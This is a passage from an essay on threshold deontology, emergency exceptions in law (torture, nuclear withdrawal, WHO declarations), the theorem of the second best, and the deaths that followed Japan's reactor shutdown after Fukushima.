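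Hollis predicted in 2025 that other states would probably tolerate Ukraine's unlawful use of mines because its situation was so extreme. Kolb worries about the states that have not yet joined such treaties. Under Article 20, a government can leave while it fears an attack but not after the attack has begun, so it may decide to leave early or never to join. Norway, which also borders Russia, has so far stayed in.

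## Exceptions for catastrophe

Ukraine holds that even a treaty ban without exceptions has to give way when a nation may be destroyed. Moral philosophers have the same disagreement about killing and torture. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody may violate people's rights for the sake of a larger good, not even to prevent a greater number of violations. In a footnote he wondered whether this holds absolutely or whether one may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, remarks that Nozick nearly takes back here the absolutism he seems to endorse elsewhere.

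Nozick's view belongs to deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. Absolutist deontologists think such acts are wrong whatever happens. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists agree with absolutists until the harm at stake passes a certain level, beyond which consequences determine what one may do.

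Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) gives two cases that show the appeal of threshold deontology. Leona is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting his organs. Janik has discovered nuclear devices that will kill everyone between Washington and Boston. He can deactivate them only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. Most people think Leona must not kill her patient. Many of them also think Janik may kill the bystander, and threshold deontology gives both answers.

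### Where is the threshold?

The best-known defender of the view is Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, who set it out in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). The paper responded to an Israeli commission of inquiry that had largely defended the methods the country's security service used on terrorist suspects. Moore thinks it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but he denies that one should allow a nuclear war rather than torture one innocent person. He compares a prohibition to a dam. Good consequences can build up behind it without making the act permissible, until they spill over the top. On Ross's account, by contrast, every unit of good that breaking a promise would do counts against the duty from the start.

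The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A fixed threshold is the same for every prohibition. A sliding threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail needs much less justification than stepping on a baby. Some philosophers also apply thresholds to permissions. If we may normally spend our money on our own projects while strangers die, that permission might no longer hold when enough strangers would die.

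Alexander (2000), the main critic, makes the basic objection in *Deontology at the Threshold* that any threshold is arbitrary. If one may torture an innocent person to save 100 lives, why not to save 99, or why not require 2,000? Moore replies that heaps exist even though nobody can say how many stones make one. This answers the demand for an exact number, but it does not explain why the threshold should be in the hundreds rather than the millions, or why lives that counted for nothing at 50 should become decisive at 100. Even if nearly everyone intuitively chose the same number, Alexander would want to know why that intuition should settle the matter.

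Some defenders replace the single number with a range. For example, killing the innocent person might be optional if it would save between 50 and 100 lives, and required if it would save more than 100. This fits how people gradually become less sure of their verdicts as the number of lives rises, but it requires two cutoffs instead of one.

Moore returned to the problem in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), where he argues that the threshold looks like a foreign addition only if we misunderstand what happens below it. On his view the more stringent obligation always prevails, and this is the prohibition below the threshold and the obligation to prevent the disaster above it. This is a better answer than the comparison with a heap, because it gives one explanation for both halves of the theory. But it needs a measure of stringency that does not simply assume the verdicts, and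 such a measure is hard to find. A sliding threshold may also recommend exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. A threshold deontologist may not mind this much, because under that theory Leona should still leave her patient alone.

### Just below the threshold

Alexander's other objection is that any threshold produces strange results in cases near it. Suppose again that the threshold for torture is 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages next to bombs, and the police can make him talk by torturing his innocent mother. After they begin, he reveals one hostage's location. Only 99 lives are now at stake, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person.

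In a second story there are only 99 hostages, so the police may not torture the mother. They lure a man in a wheelchair into the blast area, which brings the number to 100. They then torture her, and everyone survives, including the man. By endangering one more person, the police have made the torture permissible.

A defender can reply to the hostage story that the police should judge the torture as one continuous course of action, which saves 100 people and so is justified until the last hostage is safe. This reply works, but it treats two police forces differently even when each holds the mother and has 99 hostages left to find. The force that started with 100 may continue, while the force that started with 99 may not begin. In the case of the man in the wheelchair, the defender can refuse to count any danger that the police created. Hungary's plea of necessity over the Danube dams failed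 partly for a similar reason.

Alexander also complains that, above the threshold, the theory treats the people it sacrifices as expendable resources. Johnson replies that the prohibition still binds Janik when he permissibly acts against it. She compares him with Claudia, a rich woman who can save 10,000 people by giving away a small part of her fortune. Claudia may act without hesitation and feel proud afterwards. If Janik felt the same about cutting open a bystander, we would worry about his character. Johnson thinks he ought to feel "tragic remorse", a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze, and that he may owe reparations. Like Morty's promise, the duty not to kill is outweighed but not cancelled. This convincingly explains what the victim is owed, but it doesn't help locate the threshold.

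### Small risks of doing something forbidden

In these stories, the agent knows what will happen. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what an absolutist should do when she is uncertain. In their example, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting its skier. Suppose morality requires you to kill a murderer to protect his victims but absolutely forbids you to kill someone who is endangering people by accident. You don't know whether either skier intends to kill.

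If an absolutist forbade shooting whenever there was any chance that the skier was innocent, the same reasoning would forbid almost every act, because almost every act has some chance of being of a forbidden kind. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong could never be sure that she was not breaking one she had forgotten, and courts could never punish anyone. If the prohibition applied only when innocence was certain, it would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to set the required probability of innocence somewhere between these extremes.

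Suppose the limit is 5%, so that nobody may impose more than a 5% chance of an innocent death. You think there is a 4% chance that each skier is innocent, and the chances are independent. Shooting either one is within the limit. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

So you may shoot the left-hand skier, you may shoot the right-hand skier, and you may not shoot both.

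Huemer objects to this on the grounds that if it is all right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and all right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it should be all right to do both. He includes "whether or not" to exclude cases where the two acts interact, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. Shooting one skier, by contrast, doesn't change what happens when you shoot the other.

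Philosophers have offered several ways out.

Another proposal is to apply the limit to all the risks a person takes, counted together. Having shot one skier, you would have used up most of your allowance. Huemer applies the idea to juries. A juror who has already voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need much stronger proof in her next trial than a juror who had taken no such risk. The problem is worse for a whole court system. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5% limit, a million convictions would still be expected to include 50 innocent people. The system would be far over the limit, and no realistic standard of proof would bring it under.

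A principle could limit the risk imposed on each person. A court system would satisfy this limit because it imposes only a tiny risk on any one of us. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The limit forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, because no resident faces more than a 10% risk.

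Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that each choice should be judged separately, because a series of choices has no overall risk that could break the limit. Deontologists already refuse to trade one choice against another, since they think it wrong to tell a lie now to avoid having to tell five later. You therefore make two choices about the skiers, even if you can hit both with one bullet. But if the only possible shot would hit both, you make one choice. Its 7.84% risk breaks the limit, so you must let twenty people die, although you would have been allowed to save them if you could also have shot the skiers one at a time. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

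Tarsney also offers a reason for having a limit at all. Suppose you are unsure whether you promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and you would rather go to a match. If keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom, then once it is likely enough that you promised, helping her is at least as likely as going to the match to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. In the simplest case, the limit is a 50% chance that you promised. That number is not arbitrary, but Tarsney says it is much too lax for serious wrongs; a judge, for example, can't ignore a 49% chance that the prisoner is innocent.

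**Ignoring abnormal risks.** In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith, who developed the normality reading, considers the view that a death is worse than any number of headaches. This view seems to imply that you may never drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because you might kill someone on the way. Letting people ignore tiny probabilities would avoid this, but tiny probabilities add up, as they do with the skiers. Smith proposes instead that people may ignore a risk when the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal. Two abnormal accidents are no more normal than one, so these risks don't accumulate. But nearly every catastrophe is abnormal, so someone who reasoned this way could ignore the chance of a meltdown at one nuclear plant, and keep ignoring it as the number of plants rose into the thousands. Smith's view permits caution about such risks but doesn't require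 it.

Huemer prefers to give up the idea that the duty not to kill an innocent person has infinite weight. If the weight against an act that is certain to kill an innocent person is a very large but finite W, the weight against an act with a 4% chance of killing one is 0.04 × W. When the benefits of each shot outweigh that, the benefits of both outweigh 0.08 × W, and the puzzle disappears. The duty is then a strong pro tanto duty of the kind Ross described, which only an extreme situation can outweigh.

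Tarsney, who tries to help the absolutist, also gives an argument that shows how hard it is to allow small risks of killing without also allowing someone to knowingly kill a few people to save many. Suppose someone takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten, and does so a thousand times with different people. She will almost certainly kill somebody, and on average she will kill ten people to save 10,000. The case can then be changed in small steps, such as having her take all the risks at the same moment or with one button, and no step seems to make a moral difference. In the last case, she knowingly kills ten named people to save 10,000. An absolutist who allows the original risk but forbids this killing has to explain which step made the act wrong.

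This argument is strongest when the prohibition depends on a fact the agent may not know, such as whether a skier is innocent. It is much weaker against a ban on torture. An interrogator may not know whether there is a bomb or whether the prisoner knows where it is, but she nearly always knows whether she is torturing him. A ban on torture can therefore be absolute without forbidding everything else.

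### Torture, withdrawal and nuclear weapons

International law does ban torture in this way. Under Article 2 of the United Nations Convention Against Torture (1984), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify it. Shany, in *The Prohibition Against Torture and Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment and Punishment*, contrasts this with most norms of human rights and humanitarian law, which are meant to balance interests. A government that left the convention would still be bound, because the ban is also a rule of customary law from which no state may depart.

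Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a government may suspend, or "derogate" from, most other rights, such as free movement and assembly, in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must proclaim the emergency officially, do no more than the situation strictly requires, and inform the other countries that have joined the covenant. The covenant also lists rights that a government may not suspend even in an emergency, including the bans on torture and slavery. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause.

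The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) deals with catastrophe by letting a state withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were.

North Korea has twice invoked the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. In March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave notice, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the inspectors' bias. Britain, Russia and the United States publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events of the required kind. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003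 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice was left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then demanded that it retract the withdrawal. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left.

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the use of nuclear weapons at the request of the United Nations General Assembly. The judges found no rule that specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, none that bans them comprehensively. But the laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The judges concluded that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules and would therefore generally be unlawful.

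In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. It gave three main reasons. Every state has a right to survive and to defend itself, a considerable number of states had relied on nuclear deterrence for many years, and the judges lacked the facts to say that every possible use would break the laws of war. Some states had argued that small nuclear weapons could be used far from civilians, but none had shown that such use would not escalate.

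The fourteen judges divided seven to seven on this paragraph, and it passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The dissenters had different reasons. Three thought nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Others thought the law permits some uses, or objected, as Britain's Rosalyn Higgins did, that a court should not decline to say what the law is.

A threshold deontologist would recognise the opinion's structure, a general prohibition with a possible exception when national survival is at stake. The opinion also has the weakness Alexander complains of, because the court did not explain what counts as survival. A state might take it to mean the lives of its people, its independence or only its present government.

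### Who decides that the emergency is real?

These rules differ most in who applies the clause.

| Rule | Who decides that the emergency is real | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on torture | Nobody, because no emergency counts | Not applicable |
| Suspension of other rights in Europe | The government | The European Court of Human Rights |
| Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The government | No court, though the Security Council can impose sanctions |
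| Nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence | The government that has them | Nobody in time |
| Trade restrictions for national security | The government | A World Trade Organization panel, in part |
| International health emergency | The head of the World Health Organization | Nobody, though states can ignore the advice that follows |

The withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is self-judging, meaning that the state that wants to withdraw decides whether the conditions for withdrawal are met. The duty to give reasons restrained North Korea somewhat in 1993, when it was still negotiating, but not in 2003. The clause also doesn't stop a state from citing a crisis it caused. Even so, no other member has withdrawn this way, and the treaty would probably have attracted fewer states without the clause. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose parties undertake "never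 under any circumstances" to have or use the weapons, contains nearly the same clause, with a longer notice period.

A state that judges for itself when an exception applies can also change the threshold without anyone else's agreement. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack put the very existence of the state in jeopardy. The November 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

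A government can lose when a court reviews its claim of an emergency. A group of Greek colonels seized power in 1967 and suspended rights, claiming that communists were about to take over. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they could reach the court. The commission placed the burden of proof on the government, and in 1969 it found that there had been no such emergency and that the police were torturing prisoners. Greece left the Council of Europe rather than face expulsion. The decision deprived the colonels of their legal excuse, but Greeks regained their rights only when the regime fell in 1974. Since then, European judges have rarely rejected a government's claim of an emergency. They usually accept it and ask whether the measures were excessive.

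The world's main trade treaty lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel adopted a compromise, under which the member judges what is necessary but the panel decides, as a question of fact, whether there is an emergency. It found that there had been one between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, so Russia won the case. In 2022 another panel found that no such emergency justified American steel tariffs. The United States rejected the finding and kept the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that no longer had any judges.

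Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization, who is not a party to the dispute, decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and since September 2025 the Director-General can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The United States rejected the amendments.

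This procedure removes a government's incentive to declare an emergency to escape its duties, but countries dislike being the site of an emergency, because trade and travel suffer. The organisation declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak, and independent reviewers criticised the delay. In January 2020 the expert committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the declaration came a week later. In contrast, critics thought the organisation had overreacted to the mild influenza pandemic of 2009. The Director-General can overrule the committee, as he did in July 2022 when most of its members advised against declaring an emergency over mpox.

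A World Health Organization emergency declaration does not release any state from a treaty, and the recommendations that follow are not binding. Many governments closed their borders in 2020 against the organisation's advice. States can more easily let an outsider decide whether there is an emergency when little depends on the decision, and no nuclear-armed state has offered to let an outsider decide whether its own survival is at stake.

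### Should any ban be without exceptions?

Janik's case illustrates the argument against such bans. If a ban on killing or torture has no exceptions, he must let millions of people die to spare one bystander, though the millions are just as innocent. A government that believed its people were about to be annihilated would also be likely to ignore the ban, and a rule that everyone expects officials to break in a crisis may lose authority in ordinary times.

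The case for prohibitions without exceptions is mostly about the people who would claim an exception. *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* quotes Albie Sachs, a South African lawyer whom the apartheid security police tortured, as saying that there is no ticking bomb in "99.9 percent" of cases of torture. His number is an impression rather than a statistic, but it illustrates the argument.

Suppose that of every 1,000 claims that torture is needed to stop an attack, one is genuine, and that the attack would kill 1,000 people. Count each death as 1 unit of harm and each needless torture as 10. Allowing the exception causes 999 × 10 = 9,990 units of harm. Refusing it results in 1,000, even if torture would certainly have worked, so the ban is much better. But if the genuine attack would kill a million people, refusing the exception results in a million units of harm, and the ban is much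 worse. The ban would then be better only if fewer than about 1 claim in 100,000 were genuine.

Claiming a million deaths is as easy as claiming a thousand, which is a problem for the view that the ban on torture should yield when the claimed disaster is large enough. If a rule makes an exception only for enormous disasters, people who want to torture will describe enormous disasters, and a smaller proportion of the claims will be genuine. *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* records how General Albano Harguindeguy, one of the chief perpetrators of Argentina's "dirty war", used a hypothetical case to justify the regime's actual torture of its opponents. He asked his listeners to suppose that a bomb was about to go off in an apartment building with two hundred people inside. Under a ban without exceptions, a court can simply reject his argument, but under a threshold rule somebody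 has to establish what the prisoners knew.

An exception can also spread when the people using it are not lying. After the Israeli commission of 1987 accepted "moderate" physical pressure to prevent terrorism, interrogators came to use it routinely. The human rights group B'Tselem estimated in 1998 that they were using methods amounting to torture on at least 850 people a year. *“Moderate” Torture on Trial* (Imseis 2001) examines the September 1999 judgment in which Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service had no authority to use such methods. An interrogator who used them in a true emergency could still plead necessity if prosecuted.

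This arrangement, a strict ban with possible mercy afterwards, is the best reply to Janik's case. It lets an official act in a genuine emergency if he is sure enough to risk prison, and it discourages anyone who is less sure. A German court did something similar after a kidnapping in 2002. The Frankfurt police had arrested a man for kidnapping an eleven-year-old boy, and believed the boy might still be alive. A deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, had an officer threaten the kidnapper with severe pain, and within minutes the man revealed where the boy was. The boy was already dead. The court convicted Daschner and the officer but gave them only a warning, with fines they would have to pay if they offended again.

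In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a police threat to hurt a suspect was unlawful even though its purpose was to save a life, and that the officers' penalties were too light to deter others. The second finding shows the limit of mercy as a solution, because officials who can count on mercy know in advance that they have an exception.

Mercy from a court is no help with nuclear weapons, because the courts may not survive their use. A ban on their use can only work beforehand, through training, planning and what each side expects of the other. An exception for national survival affects all of these, since a state that plans to use the weapons in an extreme case must keep them ready. But a state that gave up its own exception while believing that its enemy kept one might invite the attack it feared. The argument from false claims therefore supports an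 absolute ban on torture better than an absolute ban on nuclear deterrence, because a state that stops torturing loses little even if others continue.

Genuine emergencies raise another problem because exceptions made for them can outlast them. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Britain may have been justified in bombing German cities during what he called a "supreme emergency", when it stood nearly alone against the Nazis and had no other effective weapon. That emergency had passed by 1942, but the bombing continued for three more years, and most of its civilian victims died in those years. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, the temporary recommendations issued for an emergency expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

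## When other things cannot stay equal

A philosopher who invents two matching cases can stipulate that every other factor stays fixed, but a government can't. When a state destroys its missiles or closes a border, other people react, and something usually replaces what it gave up.

Suppose a town closes an old bridge because it might collapse. The principle "other things being equal, close unsafe bridges" is hard to dispute. Drivers now take a longer road through the hills, where more of them crash, and ambulances take longer to reach the far bank. The closure itself made other things unequal, without any emergency or unusual circumstance. On the no-defeater reading, the crashes may defeat the principle, but the town has to predict them to know that.

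### The theorem of the second best

Economists met this problem in the 1950s. They had shown that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets reach a "Pareto efficient" outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Real markets never meet all the conditions, and when some cannot be met, a government does not necessarily improve the outcome by meeting as many of the others as it can.

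Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if something prevents one condition of the best outcome from holding, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". This is called the theorem of the second best. For example, it is efficient for travellers to pay the full cost of their journeys. But if drivers don't pay for the congestion they cause, charging train passengers the full cost may push more people onto the roads, so cheaper train tickets may be better.

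The proof uses calculus. Let F be the total value of an outcome with n goods, and let G describe the limits on producing them together. Fᵢ is how much value a little more of good i adds, and Gᵢ is how much of the available capacity it uses up. At the best outcome, every good i satisfies

Fᵢ ÷ Fₙ = Gᵢ ÷ Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which people could swap good i for good n without losing welfare. The right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If the two rates differed, some change in production would increase welfare.

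Suppose that for good 1 the two sides must differ by some factor k, perhaps because of a tax that nobody can remove. Lipsey and Lancaster found that in the best outcome possible under this constraint, the conditions for the other goods also include correction factors, which equal 1 only in special cases.

### Two rivals and their weapons

A simpler calculation shows how a principle about one party's conduct can go wrong. Let x and y be the shares of their weapons that two rivals give up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and let the value of the result be

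V = 10 − 4(x − y)² − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

The last two terms subtract something for the weapons each side keeps. The term with the 4 subtracts more for an imbalance, which might tempt the stronger side to attack. The best outcome is x = y = 1, with a value of 10.

If the first side refuses to give up anything, x = 0 and the value becomes 9 − 4y² − (y − 1)². This is highest when −8y − 2(y − 1) = 0, or y = 0.2, which gives 8.2. If the second side also keeps everything, the value is 8, and if it gives up everything, the value is 5. "Other things being equal, more reduction is better" therefore fails when the other side does not reduce. For any x, the best y is 0.8x + 0.2, and further reductions by the second side lower the value.

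So far x has stayed fixed, but a rival can also respond. Suppose both sides have given up half their weapons, an outcome with a value of 9.5, and the second side then gives up the rest.

| What the first side does next | x | y | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up the rest too | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Stays at half | 0.5 | 1 | 8.75 |
| Rearms completely | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Keeping other things equal here means assuming that the first side stays at half, so the comparative reading covers only that case. But whether the second side should disarm depends on which of the three responses the first side would make. People who favour disarming alone often expect the rival to follow, while their opponents expect it to take advantage. Both camps can accept the same principle and formula. AI companies rely on a similar prediction about their rivals when they argue against pausing alone.

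### Does the theorem reach moral principles?

In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) argues that the theorem is a result about maximising anything at all, so it can apply wherever we judge options by several criteria and can't fully satisfy all of them together. Many political philosophers have read it more narrowly, as affecting only the means to our ideals. They have thought that if we can't have every institution of an ideal society, we may need quite different institutions, but freedom and equality remain as important as before.

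Wiens distinguishes "level principles", which set how much of something there should be (every citizen's basic needs should be met), from "ratio principles", which set how two things should be balanced (basic needs come before equal political rights). In his model, a society's value is the product of its freedom, equality and security, and more equality or security means less freedom. He calculates that if a society must have twice the ideal ratio of freedom to security, the best available society also departs from the ideal ratio of freedom to equality. So when one balance in an ideal is out of reach, we should not necessarily keep the others.

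His numbers illustrate this less well than they seem to. If f, e and s stand for freedom, equality and security, both of his ideal ratios simplify to the same equation, f = 2e²s². Breaking one ratio therefore breaks the other, so the society could not have broken one and kept the other.

A different example avoids the difficulty. Suppose a society can divide 3 units among freedom, equality and security, and the society's value is again the product of the three amounts. The ideal is 1 unit of each. Now suppose the society must have twice as much freedom as security.

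| Policy | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ideal, now out of reach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep equality level with security | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Keep equality level with freedom | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| The best policy available | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The society could still keep equality in its ideal balance with either of the others, but it does best by keeping neither balance, which supports Wiens's conclusion.

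Wiens also limits the theorem's scope. He argues that when a society can't reach the ideal level of one criterion, the adjustments are the ones we would expect. In his model, if equality can't rise above 0.6, security should rise to compensate, and the ideal balance of freedom and security survives. By this standard the arms example is not strictly an instance of the theorem, because it fixes one side's level. Even at y = 0.2, the best outcome is still the one where neither a little more nor a little less reduction by the second side would help. Only the amount of reduction that meets this condition changes.

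This helps little when a principle specifies the amount. "Disarm" and "do not release the product until it is safe" are much closer to level principles than to ratio principles. An interaction between the two sides' choices is enough to make full compliance worse than none, whether or not the theorem applies.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the theorem shows much about ideals in general. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he points out that it concerns ratios, so the best achievable state may still share some levels with the ideal. In the example with 3 units, equality stays at exactly 1. He also notes that the theorem needs quantities that trade off against each other and are not "separable". Quantities are separable when the contribution of each doesn't depend on the amounts of the others.

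Schwarz suspects that things valuable in themselves are separable, so their values add up. If having more of each is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal, as long as we measure closeness by those things. Weapons reductions matter mainly as a means to something else, such as fewer deaths in war. Giving up a fifth of the weapons may be closer to the ideal, measured in lives, than giving up all of them.

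This is a good reason to describe ideals in terms of what ultimately matters. But the view that happiness is good only for people who deserve it implies that some basic goods interact. Even if they don't, when one achievable state has more freedom but less security than another, we can't tell which is closer to the ideal without deciding how much freedom and security count. Closeness to the ideal is then no easier to judge than value, so Schwarz's proposal gives little guidance about what to do.

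### The fallacy of approximation

The philosopher David Estlund uses "fallacy of approximation" for the mistaken assumption that the option most like the best one must be the next best. Hammerton and Patra adapt one of his examples in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* A doctor prescribes one pill for a dangerous heart condition and a second to control the first pill's severe side effects. If one is out of stock, taking the other alone may be a bad idea, although it is closer to the full prescription than taking neither. But if the prescription is a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, either one alone is better than nothing.

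Estlund traces the fallacy to the assumption that adding another of the ideal's valuable features always improves an option. Hammerton and Patra think this diagnosis is too narrow, since people also wrongly assume that getting closer to the ideal amount of a single feature is always an improvement. In their example, a financial adviser recommends that a saver pay an extra $1,000 into a pension, but only because the government will add to it. The saver has only $900 and pays that. This is sensible if the government matches every dollar. If it pays a single bonus for contributions of at least $1,000, the $900 earns no bonus and the saver should have kept it.

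Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, the remaining conditions *need not* hold at the second best. Some philosophers have wrongly reported that they *must not* hold. The theorem also applies only to quantities that vary smoothly, but many moral principles concern acts that one either does or doesn't do, such as keeping a promise. For these, the theorem offers an analogy at most.

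On Hammerton and Patra's account, a person who approximates picks out the features that seem relevant, ranks the options by how similar they are in those features, and infers that their values follow the same order. This can be reasonable if she treats the conclusion as probable. Someone who knows that her two prescriptions treat unrelated minor conditions can sensibly conclude that taking one is better than taking neither, even if she has lost the instructions. Her conclusion depends on knowing that the pills don't interact.

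### When one principle is safe to follow alone

Following a principle on its own is safest when its benefits don't depend on what else happens. If we remove the term 4(x − y)² from the arms formula, the second side should give up all its weapons whatever the first side does. The ban on torture is closer to this case than nuclear disarmament is.

The clause is also easier to apply when the person acting is a small part of a large system. Whether Morty meets his friend at the station has almost no effect on whether other people keep their promises, so he can treat their conduct as fixed. A government that controls a third of a country's electricity supply can't treat the price of electricity as fixed.

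Where neither condition holds, small steps are often safer than full compliance. In the arms example, the second side can start by giving up 0.2. If the first side also wants to maximize V, its best reply is 0.36, the second side's next step is 0.488, and the two sides gradually approach full disarmament. If the first side never responds, the opening step has still raised the value from 8 to 8.2. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind for the Cold War, in which one side would announce and carry out small concessions and invite the other to reciprocate. But small steps fail where there is a cliff, as with the pension bonus, and a rival that values its own advantage above balance has no reason to follow.

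### Japan's reactor shutdown

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and several reactors melted down. Within 14 months, every reactor in Japan had stopped. The principle "Other things being equal, do not run a reactor that may be unsafe" is as plausible as any in this field. But nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced most of it by burning imported coal, gas and oil. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years, and prices rose as well.

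Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. They collected monthly data on electricity prices, household spending on electricity, weather and deaths for 2007 to 2014 from Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28% of the population.

The study relies on differences between regions. Before the accident, the nuclear share of a region's electricity ranged from zero to 44%. From January 2011 to December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Companies needed the government's permission to raise household prices, so prices jumped at different times in different places, mostly for reasons unrelated to how much electricity households wanted. The study can therefore compare the same city before and after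 a jump, while adjusting for seasons and for changes that affected every city.

They found that households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, mostly in winter. In Japan, electric air conditioners are the main source of heating as well as cooling. The researchers then estimated how many more people die in months with very cold days, and found that this number grows when electricity costs more. They calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, and more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. For comparison, they cite an earlier projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people.

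The main challenge comes from He and Tanaka (2023), who argue in *Energy Saving May Kill* that prices explain only about 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and that government campaigns explain much more. The campaigns set regional savings targets of up to 15% and asked people to use fans, or to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka found that hot days became deadlier in regions with higher targets, and that ambulance calls for heatstroke rose too. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly among older people. That is almost seven times the annual rate in the other study, which found extra deaths in winter and no clear effect of prices in summer.

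Both studies attribute deaths to reduced electricity use, but they differ on why people used less and in which season most of the deaths occurred. Regions that had depended on nuclear power tended to have both higher prices and stricter targets, so the two causes are hard to separate and the two death totals can't simply be added together.

The winter estimate has other weaknesses. Neidell and colleagues had no direct data on electricity use and inferred it from spending data, which exclude people who live alone and may respond differently to a price rise. Extending the result from the largest cities to the whole country is also a guess.

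The comparison with 130 radiation deaths is more misleading than any of these. It leaves out the more than 2,000 deaths that officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed to the strain of evacuation and displacement. It also counts deaths from radiation that had already escaped, which stopping other reactors could not have prevented. The relevant comparison is with the accidents the shutdown might have prevented, which the study doesn't estimate.

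Even so, the measures that came with the shutdown very likely caused deaths. Neidell and colleagues conclude that when we abandon something as a precaution, we replace it with something that has its own risks. This also happened in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimates that about 1,500 more people than usual died on the roads that year.

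It doesn't follow that Japan should have kept the reactors running. The government could have shut them down and paid for old people's heating, or clearly exempted old people from the energy-saving campaign. That would have prevented some of the deaths without giving up the principle about unsafe reactors. When following a principle makes something else worse, it is sometimes better to undo that change than to break the principle.

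### Why not calculate everything?

One reply is that the only fault in moral reasoning is that people leave things out. If they counted every effect of each option, they would need neither the clause nor approximation. In the arms example, the formula does give the right answer for every x.

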